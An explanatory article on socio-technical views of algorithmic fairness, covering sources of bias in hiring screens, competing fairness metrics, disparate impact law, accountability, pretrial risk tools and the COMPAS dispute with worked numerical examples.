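# Socio-technical accounts of algorithmic fairness: design decisions, data practices and accountability

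## What fairness, disparate outcomes and accountability mean

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research and law concerned with computer systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a visit from a fraud investigator. Work in the field often starts from a disparate outcome, which is a difference between groups in who receives a benefit, a burden or an error, whatever the cause. Much of the technical literature treats fairness as a property of the software that a programmer can measure in its inputs and outputs and then adjust. In socio-technical accounts, this view is too narrow because the outcome also depends on people, institutions, rules and data.

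A socio-technical system combines technical and social components, and its technology needs both humans and machines to work as intended. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) takes this definition from Science and Technology Studies, the social study of how people make and use technology. For example, a program that scores job applications is a technical system. The socio-technical system also includes the recruiter who reads the scores, the manager who sets the number of interviews, the personnel files the program draws on and the employment law that applies to it.

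In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. A hiring program could show all three if its makers copied an employer's existing preference for certain universities, its text reader misread unusual CV layouts, and the employer later used it in a country with a different school system. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst examined bias in machine learning, the technique by which software derives a rule from past examples, under American employment law. They argued that discrimination by such software is almost always unintentional, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court.

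### Making a hiring screen

A company that runs call centres might receive more applications than its recruiters can read and want software to score each one, so that recruiters interview only the applicants with the best scores. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) names seven ways such a project can harm a group and ties each to a stage of the work.

Before building the model, the company has to define a good employee. Its files don't measure "good" directly. They record length of service, calls handled per hour and supervisors' ratings, and somebody must pick one as the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, submitted to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, Barocas and Selbst (2015) wrote that reasonable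 people will disagree about the definition of "good". They added that some definitions can disadvantage protected groups, those defined by a trait such as race, sex, age or disability, more than others. Length of service, for instance, would count against people who are more likely to leave work to care for a relative.

Whatever the company picks will be a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what it cares about. Suresh and Guttag call it measurement bias when the proxy is a poor stand-in, or a worse one for some groups than for others. Their example is factories where managers count workers' errors. If managers at one factory watch workers more closely, they will record more errors, even if those workers are just as careful as workers elsewhere.

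Next the developers gather the records of past applicants and employees, each labelled with the value of the target variable. If recruiters used to reject graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, software trained on their decisions can do the same. The records may also contain too few members of some group for the model to predict well for them, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Barocas and Selbst imagine a job at which a handful of older employees excel, with credentials quite unlike those of the younger majority. A model trained on those records will probably give the older workers' strengths little weight. Historical bias is harder to remove, because it remains even when measurement and sampling are perfect. A workplace hostile to women might rate everyone accurately by the same standard and still record weaker results for women, because the hostility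 damaged their work.

These faults need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented cases. A medical researcher notices that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, adds more women's records, and sees it improve. Her co-worker, whose model seldom rates women as suitable laboratory technicians, also adds more women, but nothing changes. His labels were human ratings of candidates, and further ratings from the same source had the same slant. In their notation, a function *s* draws a sample from the population, while functions *r* and *t* convert the qualities of interest, *X* and *Y*, into measured proxies, *X′* and *Y′*. Training produces a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*. Collecting more data changes *s*, but the co-worker's problem was in *t*.

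The developers must also decide which facts about an applicant the model may use. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but removed it because residential segregation ties distance to race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst admit that there is no obvious point at which a correlation with a protected trait becomes worrying, or at which a factor is relevant enough to keep regardless. Crude information can also disadvantage protected groups. A university's reputation may reveal little about job skills, and members of some protected groups graduate from the famous ones at lower rates, so a screen that relies on reputation will overlook more of their able candidates. Better information often exists, but it costs more to obtain than the name of a university.

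Training adjusts a model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, as measured by a numerical objective. Aggregation bias arises when a single model covers groups for whom the same entry means different things. For example, a two-year gap in a CV might reflect illness in one group and a string of failed jobs in another. Learning bias arises when a modelling choice widens the gap in performance between groups. Suresh and Guttag cite work in which engineers made models more compact, which reduced accuracy disproportionately for under-represented cases.

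The developers then test the model on records they held back. Evaluation bias occurs when the test data do not resemble the people the company will use the model on, or when one overall accuracy figure hides poor results for a small group. Hiring screens are harder still to test, because an employer whose records are slanted has no clean set to compare them with. Barocas and Selbst observe that such a screen will therefore do well on standard tests of validity.

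The model usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to set the threshold for an interview. The company might choose 0.6 simply because its recruiters have time for 130 interviews. Recruiters may then follow the scores too readily (automation bias), override them more often for some applicants than for others, or use them for a purpose nobody tested, such as setting starting pay. Suresh and Guttag group these problems under deployment bias, a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and how it is actually used.

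Monitoring after launch matters because applicants change and the screen affects its own future training data. The company will learn how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed, and the next version of the model will train on records that the first version helped create.

### Measures of fairness

Suppose 300 people apply, and the company somehow learns how each of them would have done in the job, including those it rejected. The counts below are invented.

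| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, advanced to interview | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Men, rejected | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Women, advanced to interview | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Women, rejected | 16 | 54 | 70 |

Here the predicted trait is doing the job well. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags as having it, which is 20 out of 100 men (20%) and 6 out of 60 women (10%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses, which is 20 out of 100 men (20%) and 16 out of 40 women (40%). Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, which is 80 out of 100 men and 24 out of 30 women, or 80% for both.

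Whether this screen is fair depends on the measure. One family of measures compares only selection rates. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) uses the usual name, statistical parity, for the requirement that a prediction be equally likely in every group. The screen fails this test because it advances 50% of men and 30% of women. It also fails a second family of measures, which compares error rates, because a woman who would do the job well is twice as likely to be rejected as a man who would. A third approach, calibration, requires that a given score mean the same thing for everyone, so that among applicants who score 0.7, the same share of women as of men would do well. The table has no individual scores, but it does show equal precision, which is roughly related to calibration. Eight in ten of the men the screen advances are suitable,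 and so are eight in ten of the women, so a recruiter who met only these applicants would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Dolata and colleagues note that no system can in general satisfy all these measures at once, so somebody has to choose among them. One guide is the harm each kind of error does. Selbst and colleagues point out that in a CV screen, a false negative ends the process for the candidate, while a false positive gives the employer a little extra work at the interview. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up who would not have reoffended. How much a given statistic matters can therefore depend on the setting.

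Some definitions of fairness do not compare group averages. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an early version of Suresh and Guttag's framework (2019), describes individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar with respect to the task, and causal fairness, which restricts the causal paths from a protected trait to the decision. Both still require a hard judgement, though a different one. For individual fairness, someone must decide which applicants count as similar, and people who disagree about whether university reputation is relevant will decide differently. All the measures also share a practical weakness. To check for a gap between men and women, the company needs to know each applicant's gender, and Dolata and colleagues warn that collecting such sensitive data may be illegal.

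### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law approaches the same gap through two doctrines, both under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. One, disparate treatment, covers formal or intentional discrimination, according to *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019). A company would commit it by having its software subtract points from women, or by searching for an innocent-looking proxy for sex in order to keep women out. Barocas and Selbst expect the disguised version to be uncommon, because discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from an expensive way to hide it.

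The legal doctrine of disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. Barocas summarises disparate impact as unjustified or avoidable discrimination, and a case proceeds in three steps. The federal government began to retreat from the doctrine in 2025.

The person suing first shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. A common yardstick is the four-fifths guideline, part of a set of federal rules on employee selection that the EEOC and several other agencies adopted on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in the table, 30%, is three-fifths of the men's 50%. The company would have had to advance 40 women to reach four-fifths.

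If the plaintiff shows a disparate impact, the employer may answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Courts differ on how strictly they apply this standard. Some accept a significant correlation between the test and job performance, and the test does not have to predict performance perfectly. Even if the employer meets the standard, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. For the call-centre company, that might be a model with a different target variable.

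A ratio below four-fifths does not by itself make a practice unlawful. The overview of the guidelines in the Federal Register (1978) states that practices with an adverse impact are illegal "unless justified by business necessity". Selbst and colleagues criticise computer scientists for turning the 80% figure into a formula and calling it "disparate impact", when it is only the first step of a legal procedure. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

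Barocas and Selbst doubted that disparate impact doctrine would catch much discrimination by machine-learning models. Machine learning finds statistical correlations, and an employer defending a model needs to show a correlation with job performance. Title VII, they wrote, "would appear to bless" the use of machine learning even where the correlation reflects past prejudice. The most difficult case is an accurate model built on a proxy such as distance from work, because its only possible fault is that it predicts too well. A faulty model should be easier to challenge, but the plaintiff would have to identify the fault and show that the employer refused to fix it. An employer that bought the software from a supplier may have no access to its workings.

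The testimony also gives a reason to be less pessimistic about the third step. Developers can define a good employee in very many sound ways, so they can try several definitions that serve the same goal and compare their effects on protected groups. People disagree about whether the law should push them to do so. Barocas and Selbst trace the disagreement to two theories of what discrimination law is for. One, anticlassification, is that decision-makers should not sort people by protected traits at all. The other, antisubordination, is that the law should undo the inferior position of disadvantaged groups. Adjusting women's scores in the call-centre screen would conflict with the first theory and might serve the aim of the second.

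### Accountability

A gap between groups can be large and well documented without anyone having to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

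Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in getting people redress. Consequences may be fines, court orders or a ruined reputation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

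The definition excludes consultation and transparency, though both often pass for accountability. Consulting job applicants before the call-centre company builds its screen may improve the design, but it happens before there is any conduct to judge. Transparency gives a forum material to work with but doesn't create the forum. If the software's supplier chooses to post its selection rates for men and women on a website, but no one has the job of reading them, the supplier is transparent without being accountable. It becomes accountable when, say, a regulator can demand the figures, ask why 16 of the 40 suitable women were rejected, and act on the answer.

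## The argument that fairness belongs to the whole system, not the algorithm

Computer scientists learn early to treat software as a black box, described by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. This abstraction lets an engineer reuse a program without asking where its data came from or who will act on its results. Selbst and colleagues argue that research on fair machine learning took abstraction too far, because fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice. Software is one part of such a system, so calling it fair on its own is a category error. The five authors are members of the field and consider most of its papers excellent on their own terms, but they object to the method those papers share.

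### Three frames

The main example is pretrial risk assessment. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, require bail, or keep the defendant in jail until trial. The tool uses past cases to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or, in some versions, commit another crime in the meantime. In most jurisdictions, the judge sees the result as a recommendation.

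The algorithmic frame, the narrowest way to study such a tool, covers only the model. Developers have already decided how to represent a defendant as data and which outcome to predict, and they ask how accurately the model predicts that outcome from the data. Nobody can define fairness within this frame because it excludes the question of whether the records or labels are biased. The data frame also covers the model's inputs and outputs, so developers can add information such as race, question the labels, repair the training data or require equal error rates. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame.

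The socio-technical frame also includes the people and institutions that turn a prediction into a decision. When people ask whether a court treats defendants fairly, they are asking about its releases, bail orders and detentions, not the risk scores.

### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that developers fall into when they leave out the social setting. One of these, the framing trap, is a failure to model the whole system over which a standard such as fairness has to hold. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes the mistake as a researcher drawing a "bounding box" around too little of the system. For instance, a developer might promise that a risk tool will keep the racial disparity below some percentage at certain thresholds. The promise assumes that judges follow the tool, but studies of courts have found that they do so inconsistently.

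Suppose that in each of two groups, 1,000 defendants would commit no crime if released. The tool wrongly flags 200 of these defendants in each group as high risk, so its false positive rate is 20% in both. Judges then override some of these flags, but more often in one group than in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags from the tool | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
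| Wrong flags that judges overturn | 100 (half) | 40 (a fifth) |
| Wrong detentions | 100 (10%) | 160 (16%) |

A defendant who poses no risk is 1.6 times as likely to be jailed in group B as in group A, although the software has the same false positive rate for both groups. Judges can also detain people the tool did not flag. If *f* is the tool's false positive rate, *o* the share of wrong flags that judges overturn, and *a* the share of rightly unflagged people whom judges detain anyway, then the share of no-risk defendants who are detained is *f*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *f*)*a*. The table sets *a* to zero. If judges also detained 60 of the 800 unflagged people in group A, the rate there would rise to 16% and the gap would close, but 60 more people who pose no risk would be in jail.

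A tool with unequal error rates can even lead to equal outcomes. If its false positive rates were 20% in group A and 12.5% in group B, the overrides in the table would leave 10% of each group wrongly in jail. Equal error rates in the software are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal error rates in the court's decisions.

As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for planning the human and technical parts of a system together. A mobile phone is useless without chargers, wireless protocols, network companies, regulators and standards bodies, and a company that designed one without considering all these would fail. Similarly, the developer of a risk tool would study how judges respond to scores before promising anything about disparities.

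Developers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool into a setting it does not fit. Programmers prize reusable code, and machine learning encourages reuse by grouping problems by type of task. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all classification tasks, so the same method seems to suit all three. Some researchers have even designed a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) argues that this kind of modularity is incompatible with context-sensitive fairness. A system that equalises false positive rates might satisfy every relevant assumption about fairness in hiring but be unfair in another use.

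Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people there metered and paid for electricity. Every device has a "script", a set of assumptions about who will use it and how, and developers should write down the script and its limits. Even between two courts, assumptions that hold in one can fail in the other. However, the more a developer tailors a tool to one court's habits, the less useful it is to other courts.

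The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture everything people mean by fairness. Part of the meaning is procedural. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, even though the outcome is the same. Fairness also depends on cultural context, and people contest it politically, so legislatures, courts and social movements change its meaning over time. Writing one definition into code therefore means taking a side in those disputes.

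The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant a similar probability of reoffending for both groups. A tool generally cannot meet both standards, so a court has to choose between them on grounds other than mathematics.

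Selbst and colleagues ask whose problem each formal definition of fairness solves, without rejecting such definitions. They draw on the historian Wiebe Bijker and the sociologist Trevor Pinch, who found that rival groups each have their own idea of what a new technology is for. The groups' disagreement ends in "closure", sometimes only because a powerful group declares the problem solved. Computer scientists could close the debate about fairness by redefining fairness as something a computer can calculate. To keep the debate open, a court could use a model that people can interpret and give defence lawyers a formal way to challenge its scores.

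Developers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. Defendants may learn to lie on questionnaires like the one for COMPAS, which asked how many of their friends had been arrested. The institution's aims can also shift. Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including deterrence and rehabilitation, and a tool that scores dangerousness favours incapacitation because that is the only one with a number attached. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and "what if" exercises. In one such exercise, developers might consider what happens if officials adopt a tool to jail fewer people and a newly elected government then uses it to jail more.

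The last of the five, the solutionism trap, is the assumption that the answer must involve technology. A team that starts from a model and gradually adds context never asks whether to build the model at all. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release defendants facing nonviolent charges by default, and might then need no risk tool. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest taking the traps in reverse order, first asking whether a technical answer is appropriate. If the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, the questions raised by the other four traps still apply.

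The argument is conceptual, with illustrations. The paper shows how each trap could cause a promise of fairness to fail, but does not measure how often this has happened.

### Designing the people and the software together

Dolata and colleagues, who work in information systems, reach a similar position from a review of 310 articles on algorithmic fairness. They criticize both technical authors and social critics. Technical authors tend to assume that a classifier that is fair in isolation will stay fair once someone connects it to other software and to people. Some test their methods on American census data from the 1990s but recommend them for future use. Social critics often treat all technical methods as the same and blame only the algorithm or only its makers. Some also write as if courts had been unbiased before computers.

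Their alternative is joint optimisation, an old principle of information systems research by which an organisation adapts its working practices and its technology to each other. They argue that nobody can predict from an improvement in the technical part alone that the whole system will become fairer. In the invented court above, a developer who knew about the judges' habits could retune the tool to produce 12.5% false positives in group B. But judges who noticed the change might override the tool differently, and the gap could return. The court could instead ask judges to explain every override in writing. Which measure works better, or whether the two work together, depends on how both sides respond.

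For the same reason, Dolata and colleagues doubt the popular safeguard of a "human in the loop", an employee who must approve what the software recommends. This safeguard relies on the employee to be an independent critic, but the software directs the employee's attention to certain facts and determines the form of the decision. Employees often rationalise its output instead of checking it, and some may decide carelessly because they believe their opinion is only one vote among several. Dolata and colleagues would rather study the employee and the software as one system and test the final result.

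Dolata and colleagues also warn that separate departments can choose measures that clash. Personnel managers might stop recording gender to prevent bias, just as the IT department buys a fairness tool that needs gender data to work. This warning is practical and easy to act on, but other parts of their proposal are less so. They say that testing for biases known in advance is not enough and that an audit would have to cover all possible biases, which no organisation could do.

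### Judging a reform by its effect on inequality

Joint design could give a court a risk tool with equal error rates across groups without changing the tool's purpose. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, asks whether that would be fair, using a thought experiment about a risk tool that never makes a mistake. Suppose 40 of every 100 defendants in one group would reoffend and 20 of every 100 in another (the figures are invented). The tool flags exactly those people. Its false positive and false negative rates are zero in both groups, and a flag means the same thing for everyone, so it passes all the usual tests of error and calibration. If judges jail everyone it flags, they jail the first group at twice the rate of the second.

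Green considers this result unjust when the difference in risk comes from past and present oppression, as he argues it does between Black and white Americans. Using the perfect tool would then punish people for conditions that others imposed on their communities. He calls the usual approach "formal" because it covers only the moment of decision, and proposes a "substantive" one that also covers what comes before and after it.

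Green's method has three steps. Reformers first ask whether a gap in the data reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. They then look for remedies before and after the decision. Better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce the difference in risk before a decision is made. Governments can also make a high-risk label less harmful by jailing fewer people or by responding to risk with support. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies and saw no rise in reoffending, though this alone does not show what would have happened under the old policy.

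Reformers wait until the last step to ask whether an algorithm can help. It might streamline the clearing of old criminal records, which several states already use software to do, or direct services to the people who need them.

Green describes this as an escape from the conflict between fairness measures, but the conflict remains as long as the groups differ in risk and predictions are imperfect. His proposal makes the conflict less serious, because who gets a wrong label matters less when the label leads to help with housing than when it leads to jail. The proposal also depends on a view of what equality requires, and a supporter of anticlassification could accept every fact in Green's argument and still call the perfect tool fair.

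Software engineering and the human and social sciences still define fairness very differently. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as an absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the software. Of the other 25 papers, 23 described fairness as a product of history, power and structural inequality, and seven argued that people should refuse to build some technologies, such as surveillance systems, because nothing could make them fair.

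The contrast is partly due to the selection criteria, which for the human sciences admitted critiques of engineers' methods. The engineers also seem to know about the problem, since the difficulty their reviews mention most often is that fairness depends on context.

Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), tries to improve both approaches at once. On the statistical side, Ferrara objects to audits that compare one figure per group with a fixed threshold. In a group of ten people, one extra rejection moves the rate by ten percentage points, so an apparent disparity may be noise. Ferrara replaces the fixed threshold with a test that adapts to the size of the group and identifies groups too small to support any conclusion.

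Ferrara takes a structural approach, arguing that fairness in networks and rankings emerges from the connections between people and cannot be judged from each prediction separately. For example, a navigation app that finds the quickest route for every driver could divert passing trade from the same neighbourhood every day, even though no individual route would look unfair. Ferrara proposes measuring the pattern across the whole network, so the structural approach also needs statistics.

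### The case for algorithms

Socio-technical accounts focus on the opacity of algorithms, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that human decisions are much more opaque. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or may not know it, and nobody can rerun the decision with a man's name on the application. Researchers can find discrimination in the aggregate. When two economists sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs that differed only in the name, those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Such a result does not prove that a particular employer discriminated against a particular applicant, which is what a court usually has to decide.

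Kleinberg and colleagues divide an automated decision into two algorithms. The "screener" scores each applicant. The "trainer" builds the screener from past data, after people have chosen the target variable, the predictors and the training records. These choices and the training procedure fully determine the screener, so it cannot add a bias of its own. An investigator can therefore trace a gap in scores to a specific choice, or to differences between groups that existed before anyone applied.

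The investigator can also run experiments, such as changing one fact about an applicant to see whether the score changes, or training another model on the same data to check whether the company deliberately built a poor one. If a company says it chose punctuality as its target because it values punctuality most, she can check whether years of its performance reviews ever mentioned it.

They add that algorithms can reduce discrimination as well as reveal it. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, a program that knows each student's race can learn that those students earn better college grades than their letters suggest and adjust its predictions, although the law may forbid this. Another study they cite, of pretrial decisions in New York, found that using an algorithm could in principle reduce the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime.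 Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates, would have benefited most.

This is a serious challenge to anyone who compares software with an ideal judge. Selbst and colleagues accept part of it, since they too want developers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process. Both sides also agree that bias enters through human choices. Kleinberg and colleagues say the "Achilles' heel" of algorithms is the people who build them, and want regulation to focus on those people's choices.

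Those who make this defence say it depends on rules requiring companies to store the training data and the model and open them to examination. Without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Systems that retrain themselves constantly, such as those that place online advertisements, may leave no stored version to examine.

Overrides are a further problem. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they bring back human ambiguity but at least leave a trace, because the record shows each case in which a person departed from the recommendation. In the invented court, such records would show that judges release flagged defendants more often in group A than in group B, but they would not show the 10% and 16% figures. Calculating those requires knowing which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble. The court cannot observe this, just as the call-centre company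 cannot observe how rejected applicants would have performed. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and acknowledge that it has received little systematic study. The New York estimate also depends on what judges do, because 42% is the possible reduction if the algorithm's ranking decides who goes to jail.

Scholars still disagree about how to treat gaps that arise before the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues see them as a social problem that an algorithm did not cause but may help to address. They value algorithms for making trade-offs explicit. A university, for example, could see how first-year grades would change if it admitted more minority students. Green replies that this precision comes from holding everything else fixed. A tool that compares ways of sorting defendants into release and detention never presents a third option, such as a support programme,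 and its exact figures can make the two options look like the only ones. But his reply does not address the argument about detecting bias. A court can learn from stored records that its decisions are biased and still conclude that it should detain fewer people.

### Where the context ends

If fairness depends on context, an engineer needs to know how much context to include. A judge's decision affects the outcome, but so do the police who choose whom to arrest, the schools and housing that shape crime, and the politics that shape both. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that a suitable frame must take account of both history and the future. Taken literally, that excludes very little context, and critics object that such advice cannot guide anyone who has to deliver a working tool.

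Selbst and colleagues concede that designing for every social circumstance is impossible and that drawing a boundary around everything would remove the benefits of abstraction. They ask only that developers include at least one technical and one social element, and say openly which parts of the system their guarantee covers. This keeps the task manageable but doesn't specify which social element to choose, so a developer could satisfy the rule by modelling the court clerks but not the judges, and miss the judges' overrides.

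*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) describes society as a complex adaptive system, meaning one whose parts keep adjusting to each other. It proposes tools to help product developers identify and represent the relevant parts, though developers must still decide where to draw the system's boundary.

The fairness claim someone wants to make sets a workable limit on how much of the system to assess. If the claim is that a court wrongly detains two groups equally often, the developer can start from the detention and work backwards through everyone able to change it. That includes the judge, and the prosecutor if the choice of charge determines who receives a score. It excludes housing policy, which affects how many people are at risk but not whether the court makes mistakes equally often for both groups. Choosing what to include takes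 judgement, as it does when an engineer decides which loads a bridge must bear.

This limit works for questions about whether a guarantee will hold, but not for Green's question of whether a court should detain people for their predicted risk at all, which has no natural boundary. He wants governments to decide such matters democratically, together with the communities they affect, and the fact that an engineer can't settle them alone is not an objection to his proposal.

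Formal measures still have a role in the wider inquiry. Green's procedure returns to them when a gap reflects no social hierarchy and the decision does not create or worsen one. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness corrections to early warning systems that vendors control, calculates such measures but denies that they reveal structural injustice. It points out that breaking results down by demographic group does not address how an institution collected its data or defined its outcomes. Critics of formal measures also need them. In the example of the invented court, the case against the risk tool consists of two false positive rates, 10% and 16%, measured later in the process.

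### A strong claim and a weaker one

The claim that fairness belongs to the whole system has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, no model can be fair or unfair in itself. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) takes this position, stating that a prediction model "as such cannot be the reason for unfairness" and that only its use can be. On this view, COMPAS could create unfairness only if its output changed what happened to somebody. On the weak reading, a model can have properties that matter to fairness, but they are not enough to make the outcome fair.

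A hiring screen that subtracts points from women is faulty before any recruiter opens it, just as worn brakes are a fault in a parked car, although neither harms anyone until it is used. A defender of the strong claim could answer that the fault exists only relative to a use, since the same code would do no harm in an exercise for students. That seems right, but once somebody specifies the use, an auditor can find the fault in the model.

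*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) allows for such judgements by separating prediction from decision. It evaluates predictions by whether errors are distributed justly, and decisions by whether resources are. The paper then assumes that a wrong prediction leads to a wrong decision, which may not hold when a judge overrides the model. The separation is still useful because it lets an auditor criticise a model's errors without claiming to have assessed the court.

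Context cannot fully explain why an algorithm is morally objectionable either. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that police might use in the same unjust society, one that predicts where crimes will occur and one that processes video. The paper argues that they differ morally, and the surrounding injustice cannot explain the difference because it is common to both. The fact that one forecasts crimes while the other identifies past or ongoing ones is not a sufficient explanation, since not all predictive policing is objectionable. At least part of the explanation has to come from the algorithms and how each uses evidence.

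The weaker claim holds despite all these objections, and the override example is enough to prove it. The same tool, with the same error rates, led to a gap of six percentage points under one pattern of overrides and no gap under another. This proof assumes nothing about how real judges behave except that they are free to depart from the score. A developer can truthfully certify that a tool wrongly flags 20% of each group at a given threshold on a given set of records, but needs evidence from the court to certify that the court wrongly detains each group equally often.

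## What mathematics and simulation show

The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over the COMPAS risk score led four groups of scholars, working separately, to ask in 2016 whether any tool could meet both sides' standards, and they found that usually none can.

### The COMPAS figures

ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters matched the scores to court and jail records and looked for a new arrest within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

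| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's charge rested on the error rates and Northpointe's defence on the precision. Each side was describing the same table correctly.

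Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found a large gap in error rates both at the cutoff of 5, which some critics thought too low, and at a higher one. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

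She also calculated the effect of such a gap under a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone above the cutoff the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were twelve months and the minimum zero, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts.

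Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many of the people who reoffended when it built its two-year files. This inflates the share of people with a new arrest and the precision, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. A deeper problem is that an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. Chouldechova cites national figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "no new arrest" rows probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, every rate in the table may be misleading.

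### Why precision and error rates conflict

Chouldechova's proof needs only arithmetic. Call the share of a group with the predicted trait *p*, or the base rate. Call precision PPV (for "positive predictive value"), and the share of true cases the tool catches TPR (for "true positive rate"), which is 1 minus the false negative rate. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags TPR × *pN*. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the trait gives the false positive rate:

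FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of the first group would reoffend and only 30% of the second. In the first group, the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who would not reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders. It flags 300 people in total, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who would not reoffend, or 17%.

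If the first group's false positive rate is lowered to 17% and precision stays at 60%, the tool can catch only 26% of that group's reoffenders instead of 60%. If it still catches 60%, precision in that group has to rise to 78%, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. The court could also leave the false positive rates unequal. The formula does not establish which option is best.

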